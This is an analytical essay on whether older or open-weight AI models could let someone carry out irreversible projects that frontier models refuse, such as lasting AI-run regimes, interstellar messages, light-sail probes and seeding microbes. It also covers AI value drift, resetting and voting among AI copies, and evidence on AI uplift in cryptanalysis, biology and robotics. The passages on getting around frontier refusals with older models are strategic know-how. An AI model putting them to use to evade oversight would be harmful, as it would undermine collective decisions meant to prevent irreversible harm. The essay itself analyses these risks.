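They start with information. A written constitution leaves later readers to argue over what it means. A stored mind, either a copy of a human one or an AI designed for the purpose, could answer questions its makers never thought of, even if its owners started it up ten thousand years later.

Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. Suppose it fills 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing in a year. An institution that keeps three copies can compare them annually and restore each bit to the majority value. An error then survives only if at least two copies fail at the same bit in the same year, which happens about 3 × 10^−12 times per bit per year. Over a billion years, that would leave three trillion errors. With eleven copies, at least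 six would have to fail at the same bit in the same year, and the expected number of errors over a billion years would be about 5 × 10^−10. The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover someone who can alter them all at once. Still, this is the most secure part of the argument, and keeping the record needs no frontier AI.

The institution also has to act on what it has stored. People who work for a government have aims of their own, such as status or an early retirement. Finnveden and colleagues think that AI could eventually be more dependable than people, because its makers could train it for a single goal, test it in thousands of simulated emergencies and perhaps read its thoughts. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI the intended aims.

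Even an AI that began with the right values might not keep them. It would have to learn about a changing world, and that learning could change its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans. The institution could counter this by regularly resetting its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and let them vote.

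Voting among AI copies works well against random drift. If 101 copies each had an independent 10% chance of drifting, the majority would almost never be wrong. Voting would not help if all the copies found the same new argument convincing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a very cautious institution could keep its AI away from such arguments, stop all philosophy, or even stop technological progress. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid. This falls well short of the extreme reliability that lasting a million years would demand.

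They also mention a possibility that would limit their conclusion. If every mind that thinks hard enough about ethics reaches similar answers, an institution could keep different values only by not allowing such thinking.

The difficulty of controlling AI would be less of an obstacle to a ruler who broke a long reflection. The reflection depends on frontier models that reliably refuse to help with irreversible projects, so by then developers would presumably know a good deal about giving AI lasting aims. The ruler could start from the same published methods to train an older model to be loyal, though governing faithfully for millions of years is harder than refusing a request.

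### Rivals

Besides change from within, Finnveden and colleagues consider threats from outside. They assume an institution that already dominates the world economically and militarily. It could keep copies of everything it needed all over the planet, so no local disaster would end it. It could also watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons, founding a rival power or leaving for space. The remaining threats would be aliens, the exhaustion of usable resources and a catastrophe affecting the whole universe.

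The argument is plausible once such an institution exists. But in the scenario it describes, a large majority of the world's powers agree to set the institution up, whereas most of those powers would oppose anyone who defied a worldwide agreement to wait.

Karnofsky regards competition between societies as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. He thinks it might still end if one power gained a large enough lead in AI to control everyone else, if the major powers divided up the galaxy by treaty, or if settlements in space turned out to be much easier to defend than to attack. He calls his own earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in it.

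None of these would much help someone with an older model. That actor would have no lead in AI, and could get a treaty only if the other powers chose to offer one. Easy defence in space would help, but only if the regime reached space first and could stay in power at home in the meantime.

The regime's task is much harder than a probe builder's because it lasts much longer. Suppose rivals have the same small chance of stopping a project each year. The table shows how small that chance must be for the project to have a 90% chance of success.

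| How long the project must survive | Example | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | building and launching a probe when the design and industry are ready | 1 in 95 |
| 1,000 years | Freitas's slow route from one seed factory to a first probe | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 million years | a regime at the low end of what *AGI and Lock-in* considers possible | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 trillion years | a regime at the high end | 1 in 9.5 trillion |

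As in Ord's arithmetic about catastrophes, a regime could survive a higher risk at the start if the risk then fell quickly. But the risk to a regime with a fixed model would tend to rise, because its rivals' models would keep improving.

The regime could improve its own AI, but it would then risk the drift it was trying to avoid. The safest ways to preserve its aims are to reset its systems often, limit what they learn and stop technological progress, but doing all of that is dangerous if anyone outside is learning faster. The builder of a probe does not have this problem, because better AI elsewhere cannot undo a successful launch.

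Rivals can also bring a regime down without attacking it. East Germans could watch West German television and knew their neighbours were freer and richer. Caplan thought such comparisons weakened totalitarian states, and that a totalitarian world government would therefore be more stable than any single dictatorship.

Stronger rivals do not always act. North Korea has survived for more than seventy years beside a far richer neighbour, partly because a war would be so destructive. Davidson and colleagues note that outside powers could prevent lock-in by a regime that held only one state, but might instead sign treaties not to interfere, and those treaties could become permanent. A ruler with an older AI model might then keep one country indefinitely while everyone else decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

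Karnofsky also argues that such regimes are a worry even if each attempt to create one is unlikely to succeed, because a free society can become locked in at any time but a locked-in society cannot become free again. Even a small chance per century would therefore add up over a long reflection, and anyone protecting the reflection would have to prevent every attempt.

An older model probably couldn't keep a regime in power permanently while rivals have better AI and are willing to use it. If the rivals were gone or had agreed to stay away, an older model at the level of AGI might be enough, once someone had learned how to make its aims last. If frontier models refused to help, that would also hinder a would-be permanent ruler more than it would hinder someone launching a probe, because the same models could keep helping everyone else resist the ruler.

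## Irreversible acts that need little industry

A probe, a Dyson swarm and a lasting regime all need a large industrial base at some stage. Some irreversible acts do not, because something other than the actor produces most of the effect. A radio message has large effects only if somebody else hears it and responds. Microbes placed on a barren planet could multiply without further help.

### Three minutes of radio

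On 16 November 1974, astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent 1,679 bits towards M13, a cluster of stars about 25,000 light-years away. They used a 305-metre dish and a 450-kilowatt transmitter. The signal lasted less than three minutes and carried about 21 kilowatt-hours of energy, less than an average American home uses in a day.

Frank Drake, who designed the Arecibo message with a few colleagues, told the guests that by the time it ended, its start would be three quarters of the way to the orbit of Mars (Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message*). Nobody could have recalled it by then, because nothing can overtake a radio wave the way a fast probe can overtake a slow one.

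In 1999 and 2003 the Russian scientist Alexander Zaitsev sent a series of messages called Cosmic Call from a 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea, using about 150 kilowatts. The Texas start-up that paid for them went out of business in 2004. The messages will reach the nearest of their target stars in 2036.

Scientists use transmitters like these routinely. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches* (2026), one astronomer mentions having transmitted 450-kilowatt signals from a 70-metre antenna for more than 85 hours over about 20 years, all for research. That is about 1,800 times as long as the Arecibo message.

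A single message therefore takes only a few minutes on an existing dish, but a serious attempt to attract attention would have to go on much longer. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra et al., 2012) estimates that signalling to stars within 50 light-years for a century would cost several million dollars. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (Billingham and Benford, 2011) estimates that a beacon that could reach a civilization 1,000 light-years away would cost $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses and $6.8 billion if it transmitted continuously.

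### What Earth already gives away

Soon after the Arecibo message, the Nobel-winning radio astronomer Martin Ryle proposed banning further messages. Billingham and Benford want a moratorium until there is international consensus. They share Stephen Hawking's worry that contact could go as badly for humanity as Columbus's arrival did for many peoples of the Caribbean.

Zaitsev replied in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that American and Russian military radars have been revealing Earth's presence day and night since the 1960s. Douglas Vakoch, who heads a group that promotes messaging, and the astronomer Seth Shostak argue that any civilization somewhat more advanced than ours could detect Earth's stray signals (*Reworking the SETI Paradox*, 2020). If so, one more message would make little difference.

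*Earth Detecting Earth* (Sheikh, Huston and colleagues, 2025) calculated how far away somebody could detect such signals by observing for an hour with a telescope like the Square Kilometre Array, a very large group of radio dishes now under construction.

| Signal from Earth | Greatest distance at which it is detectable (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Radar for studying planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
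| NASA's transmissions to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4 |
| The Voyager spacecraft's own transmitter | 1 |

The first row supports Zaitsev, although radar signals have been travelling for only a few decades and have covered a small part of that distance.

The messages sent so far are also hard to read. Billingham and Benford calculate that a dish like the one at Evpatoria could read the slower part of Cosmic Call from only three light-years away, and a telescope like the Square Kilometre Array could read it from 19. The nearest target is 32 light-years away. By adding up four hours of signal, the first could detect the transmission from 108 light-years away and the second from 648, but neither could read it at those distances.

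Haqq-Misra and colleagues conclude that short or weak messages add nothing important to Earth's stray signals. Lone Signal, a company that was itself sending messages, funded their study. But Billingham and Benford, who oppose sending messages, also describe those sent so far as faint, so the claim that they are faint does not rest only on research the company funded.

The case is much weaker for a long, powerful transmission. Radar reaches far because the dish concentrates its power into a narrow beam. Evpatoria's beam covers roughly one seven-millionth of the sky. Astronomers point their radars at asteroids and planets, so any star behind the target gets a brief signal that may never be repeated. Someone who wanted a reply could choose a promising star and transmit to it for years. Haqq-Misra and colleagues treat such efforts separately and do not say whether anyone should make them. In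 *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (2018), Haqq-Misra later argued that we cannot decide whether contact would do more good than harm.

Sending a message is irreversible, but unusual in that there may be nobody to hear it, and so no effects to undo.

### A tiny craft and its launcher

A light sail is a very thin sheet that a beam of light pushes through space. In 2016 the billionaire Yuri Milner announced Breakthrough Starshot, a plan to send such sails past Alpha Centauri, and pledged $100 million for early research. *The Breakthrough Starshot System Model* (Parkin, 2018), written by the project's systems director, describes a sail 4.1 metres across that would weigh 3.6 grams, including one gram of instruments. Lasers on the ground would accelerate it to 20% of the speed of light in nine minutes, and it would reach Alpha Centauri about two decades later.

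The launcher would need optics 2.7 kilometres across, lasers producing up to 200 gigawatts of light, and storage for 63 gigawatt-hours of energy. That much energy is three million times what the Arecibo message contained, but only about 12 seconds of the world's energy supply. The energy for each launch would cost $6 million. The launcher itself would cost $8 billion, even if lasers became ten thousand times cheaper than in 2018 and optics a thousand times cheaper.

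James Benford, who co-wrote the call for a moratorium on messages, also led Starshot's sail team for several years. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026), he describes an array of 100 million small lasers that would have to work as one. He puts its size and power about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. Researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory, according to Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*. Benford hopes that demand from other industries, such as self-driving cars, will bring down the price of lasers. Starshot's bottleneck is therefore mostly industrial, and the project may have to wait for that demand.

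The project has been on hold since 2024. Philip Lubin, the physicist whose work inspired it, told Scientific American that the $100 million never arrived and that his own group received less than $200,000 over eight years. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), Benford objects that nobody has cancelled the project, and estimates that its first phase cost $25 million. He says it found credible solutions to the main problems, but experiments still have to confirm them. Researchers have made a reflective sheet 60 millimetres square and 200 nanometres thick (Greenwood, *Scientific breakthrough could slash interstellar travel to 20 years*, 2026). A full sail would need about 3,700 times that area. As of December 2026, nobody had built the spacecraft or the laser system.

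Someone willing to wait could use a much smaller launcher. The table adds two slower designs that Parkin worked out for Solar System missions and shows how long each would take to reach the nearest star. The second design is from *Cost-Optimal Laser-Accelerated Lightsails* (2022).

| Speed (share of light speed) | Sail diameter | Cost | Time to the nearest star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1 m | $8.0 billion for the launcher | 21 years |
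| 1% | 19 cm | $517 million for the launcher | 420 years |
| 0.1% | 77 m | $610 million for the laser | 4,200 years |

The 1% design assumes lasers cost a dollar per watt, a hundred times the price assumed in the faster design. The slowest craft weighs ten kilograms, so it could carry more than a few sensors.

None of these craft could stop. A Starshot sail would take pictures, fly on and change almost nothing at its destination, so launching one is irreversible only in a trivial sense. It could not deliver living things either. Parkin notes that it would vaporize if it hit a planet's atmosphere.

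### Microbes for another planet

A craft that could slow down might have a much more lasting effect by carrying microbes to a planet that is habitable but has no life, as the physicist Claudius Gros proposes. In *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), Gros argues that many planets may not stay habitable long enough for complex life to evolve unaided. Bacteria and other single-celled organisms from Earth could give evolution there a head start of three to four billion years. Gros calls this the Genesis project and says it would not be for human benefit.

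A small robotic craft would carry a gene laboratory and make the microbes after it arrived. Its task would be far easier than a self-reproducing probe's, because a microbe can already make all its own parts from suitable local material. The craft would therefore need no mine, furnace or chip factory. The microbes would spread across one planet but would not build spacecraft to reach others.

The craft would still have to slow down, and even 0.1% of the speed of light is about 18 times as fast as Voyager 1. The gene laboratory would also have to work after a very long flight. According to *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), the journey would probably take centuries or even millennia, and societies would be unlikely to pay for exploration that slow. The remaining potential funders are people who want life on another planet for its own sake and do not need to see the result.

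The main objection is that microbes from Earth could destroy life already on the target planet. Gros proposes choosing only barren planets. The sender would have to recognize them, but a telescope could easily miss life underground, and nobody could remove the new microbes from a whole planet after discovering the mistake. Gros also discusses the risk that the new biosphere would be incompatible with people who arrived later. A single mission during a long reflection could therefore rule out other uses of a planet before anyone had decided what to do with it.

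*SETI in vivo* (2017) suggests aiming the microbes at a cloud that is still forming stars, which is enormous and therefore easier to hit from light-years away than a single planet. One cloud may produce thousands of planetary systems. Planets that do not yet exist have no native life to destroy, which weakens the main objection. However, the microbes would have to survive until the planets formed, and the sender could not control where they ended up.

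Carrying life from Earth to Mars needs no new technology. Any spacecraft that lands there could bring living microbes, and space agencies clean their landers to reduce this risk. It is uncertain whether anything from Earth could grow on Mars.

### When knowledge is missing

Creating mirror bacteria would require new knowledge. These synthetic organisms would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and nobody has made one. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid et al.) warned against creating them because they might resist many of the immune defences that protect people, animals and plants. Some signatories had spent years working towards the technology. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that somebody could build such organisms within 10 to 30 years. One co-author, Sebastian Oehm, told BBC Science Focus that scientists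 have neither the ingredients nor the recipe. More factories would not supply the missing research. The group therefore wants to prevent the risk before the capability exists, and planned meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore for 2025 (*Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024)). An older AI model cannot pass on findings made after its training, so restraint by researchers and by the most capable models matters more here than control over industry.

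### Who could do these things

Having only an older AI model would not change who could send a radio message to extraterrestrials. A few people wrote the Arecibo message without AI, and the only real difficulty is getting access to a transmitter. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think nobody could enforce a ban on all transmissions, and expect that wealthy individuals or companies may decide whether to make a large attempt. Controlling the few transmitters powerful enough to matter would be easier than enforcing a total ban.

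An older AI model wouldn't help either a small group or a rich state build a laser launcher, because the small group lacks the industry and the rich state can hire the engineers. It could help more with a mission carrying microbes, by helping to design an automated gene laboratory and operating it on arrival. But engineers could probably do this work too, given a few decades, and whoever sent the mission would still need a launcher.

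These small acts also give the actor much less control than a Dyson swarm or a regime would. The outcome of sending a message depends on whoever hears it, and the outcome of sending microbes depends on how they evolve. A self-copying probe would evolve too if it made copying errors as often as living things do.

How much new industry an act needs also depends on what other people have already built. Sending a message is cheap because governments and universities have already paid for large dishes to study asteroids and communicate with spacecraft. If somebody built a laser launcher for science, launching another craft with it would take only a sail, about ten minutes of beam time and $6 million of electricity. A civilization that kept building such equipment during a long reflection would have to monitor who used it as well as who owned it.

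## What older and newer AI models add to design and to physical work

Most of the projects above need some new design, and the largest also need machines that can do physical work without people. By late 2026, companies and researchers had measured how much AI helps with both kinds of work, but in offices, laboratories and factories rather than on anything like a lunar refinery.

### When thinking finishes the job

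A digital signature scheme lets a recipient check who sent a message. The American standards agency NIST was considering HAWK and several other schemes because quantum computers may one day break the ones now in use. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

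The one researcher who oversaw the work knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, the many-dimensional grids of points that HAWK relies on. The researcher mostly advised the model on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but they had not shown whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Several copies of the model worked at once, and one gave up on the key idea too early, but another made it work.

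The attack reduced the expected work of breaking the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July 2026, as The Hacker News (2026) reported.

The job needed no factory, and the answer was easy to check, because anyone can pick a random key for the smallest version, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. The same model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but nobody can run that attack because it would need 2^105 chosen messages. The model found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Even in mathematics, checking an answer can take longer than finding it when nobody can try it out. A process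 for refining lunar soil is also slow to check, because somebody has to build the furnace first.

The work on HAWK depended on a recent model. Anthropic writes that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers. A thousand copies of a model from 2025 would probably all have failed. But if computing costs fall as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that can do such work could repeat it for about $100 after five years.

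### Ideas waiting for a laboratory

Most scientists cannot check an idea by running a program. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and surveyed more than 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They spent most of that time on more research.

About 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey may include too many frequent AI users, because it recruited people through online panels.

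James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that the experiments laboratories can automate are mostly in chemistry. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate, and automated laboratories can be extremely expensive. Anyone who wanted AI to run experiments would therefore need to pay for equipment as well as computing.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) reports similar results from 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. In the study's scenarios, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. Automating every non-physical step would multiply output by at most 15 or 16, even in these two fields, where people do little laboratory work. The study presents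 these figures as results of its assumptions, not forecasts.

### Can a model coach a beginner?

Tacit skills like those needed to build a bomb may be hard for a model to teach. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of teaching in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a set of biology tasks. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best AI models of the time.

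Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. People with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. A later analysis that pooled the results estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

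The trial had only nine successes in total, so it could not have detected a small effect on finishing the whole set. But it makes it unlikely that these models could turn most beginners into competent technicians within two months. The models ran without the filters that normally block some biology questions, so refusals probably don't explain the result.

The models in the trial are old by the standards of December 2026, so the result is a fair test of what someone could get from an older model. It is weaker evidence about a team of trained engineers, who already have the hands-on skill and might mainly need the model's knowledge. The people in the trial were more like a small group of enthusiasts than a spacefaring state, which would be closer to the team of engineers.

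### Robots at one station

A robot could do physical work itself instead of teaching people to do it. By 2026 some humanoid robots could do a single factory job almost as reliably as people. Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, has one that loads nuts at a station in its car factory. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the robot's success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in four months, one percentage point below the human rate. Xiaomi reported a 90% success rate on two newer tasks, sorting panels and folding parts bins. IIoT World describes a robot from another company, AGIBOT, that places tablets in test stations with a success rate above 99.9%. It took 36 hours to fit into the production line.

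These are the companies' own figures for narrow jobs. The 98% applies to one task, and people still have to step in (Parolari, *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, 2026). Xiaomi has since shown a robot working an eight-hour shift for the first time (Gasgoo, *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress*, 2026), but *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (Qué!, 2026) mentions doubts about how much the robots in the video did on their own.

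Robots' speed also depends on the job. A robot tapping holes in seat-belt parts took as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). In a trial at Siemens, a humanoid moved only 60 containers an hour and succeeded more than 90% of the time at picking them up and putting them down, according to the company.

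Robots do much worse in places they have not seen before. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 unfamiliar homes, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. They completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). An older model with the right training data could therefore work better than a newer one without it.

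A mine or smelter that has to keep itself running is more like an unfamiliar home than a test station, because its machines will break in ways nobody has rehearsed. Lou Lingtong, who runs Aitu, a maker of robots for sewing factories, told Xinhua that humanoid robots can do individual processes well but cannot run a whole production flow without people.

The remaining failures matter less when somebody is nearby to fix them. Xiaomi's robots keep to a 76-second cycle, so an eight-hour shift has about 380 cycles. If each cycle is one attempt, a robot with a 98% success rate fails seven or eight times a shift. If each failure takes two minutes to fix, one person could look after about 30 such robots, but only six with a 90% success rate. A factory on Earth could save a great deal of labour at either rate.

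A factory near another star would have no people to step in when a robot fails. The next table shows a robot's chance of completing a 100-step job if every step must succeed. The last column assumes that the robot notices each failure, has broken nothing, and can retry the failed step once with the same chance of success.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing 100 steps without a second try | Chance with one second try per step |
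|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 98% | 13% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99.99% |

A robot that succeeds on 90% of attempts and can recover from its failures is more likely to finish a task than one that succeeds on 98% but cannot recover. Success rates at a single station are therefore weak evidence of whether a robot could run a remote factory. The robot would also have to notice a crooked part, remove it and start again. It could not try again after some failures, such as a cracked furnace lining.

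### What a lag in months means

Someone who wanted to start an irreversible project against everyone else's wishes would probably use an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and modify. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compares these models with public closed models, which people can use only through their developers. Raschka measures how long ago the best public closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

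The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026 on an index that combines many abilities. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts it at six to seven months for the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may explain part of that difference.

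None of these figures shows whether an open model can design a probe. Kimi was 64 days behind when its developers released it on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, although it was the same model and could design the same things.

The lag matters only if a project needs an ability that the frontier has and the older model lacks. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a person would need. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can do tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). When the best closed model can complete half of all 12-hour tasks, the best open one can complete half of all tasks that take about seven hours.

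Suppose a project depends on one long design task that can't be divided. If the task would take a person five hours, both the open and the closed model can do it. If it would take ten hours, only the closed model can do it for now, and if it would take 1,000, neither can. At the same rate of progress, closed models would be able to do 1,000-hour tasks in about three years, and open models a few months later. The closed models' refusal would then delay the project by those few months.

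This example is simplified, since a score on mostly computer-based tasks does not translate directly into skill at designing furnaces. The trend might also slow, or governments might stop companies from releasing stronger open models. In that case, the abilities of the last model released would matter, regardless of how many years it fell behind. The gap would still matter in cybersecurity, because defenders may have newer models.

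### How far better design can replace testing

People disagree about whether better models will get around the bottleneck in testing, and some think they will mostly make it worse. Imperial College London's *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* argues that laboratory experiments and clinical trials cannot easily grow as fast as the number of AI-generated ideas. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validating these ideas as a new bottleneck, although the company has good reason to be optimistic about its models.

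The other view is that researchers with a good enough model need far fewer tests. Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GNoME, which predicts which materials will be stable. A biologist who trusts AlphaFold's prediction can skip a slow measurement.

But AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that the clearest breakthroughs so far have come in fields that already had plenty of well-organized data, such as structural biology and materials science. Nobody has comparable records for smelters on asteroids or electronics that have run for a thousand years, so the first builders would have to collect much of that data themselves.

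The two views partly concern different kinds of tests. Some tests help find a working design. If each proposed design has a chance p of working, a builder needs 1/p tests on average to find one that works. The table assumes each test takes three months and the builder runs them one after another.

| Chance that a proposed design works | Average number of tests | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 25 years |
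| 10% | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 2 | 6 months |
| 90% | 1.1 | just over 3 months |

A model that raises the chance from 1% to 10% saves more than 22 years, while raising it from 50% to 90% saves less than three months. Better design can thus replace a lot of searching, but most of the benefit comes before the model is very good. A builder with more furnaces could also save time by running several tests at once.

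Cleverness helps less with tests that measure how reliable a finished design is. If a machine completes n independent trials without failing, its builder can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a part fails less than once in a thousand uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, whoever designed it. Xinhua reports that a factory robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. By this rule, its error rate could still be as high as about one in 760, even if conditions never changed.

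A simulation could replace some of these trials if the builder had reason to trust it. That trust usually comes from a record of correct predictions about similar machines, and engineers have no such record for machines meant to run unattended for centuries.

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues cannot settle the disagreement, because a model that makes ideas easier to generate will increase demand for laboratory time even if each discovery needs fewer experiments than before. To settle it, researchers would have to count tests per success. For example, they could give several teams the same furnaces and artificial lunar soil, have some use an older model and the rest the newest, and count how many melts each team needed to produce usable metal. If the newest model cut the number tenfold, that would support the view that intelligence can replace most experiments. If all the teams needed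 about as many, testing would remain the limit, and the newest model would add little.

Researchers could also ask a model to forecast the results of experiments in a field with little existing data before anyone ran them. Accurate forecasts would suggest that the model could make some of those experiments unnecessary. Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models would show whether AI has become better at coaching beginners, although coaching is a different skill from designing something new.

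For new kinds of machinery, present evidence suggests that better models will probably greatly reduce the work of finding a working design, but reduce the work of proving it reliable much less. A builder in a hurry has good reason to want the newest model. One with a century available could run all 100 tests in the table's first row four times over, so an older model with a 1% chance of being right would be good enough. But a model with no chance of being right, like those that could not break a basic cipher a year before HAWK was broken, would still fail after a thousand tests.
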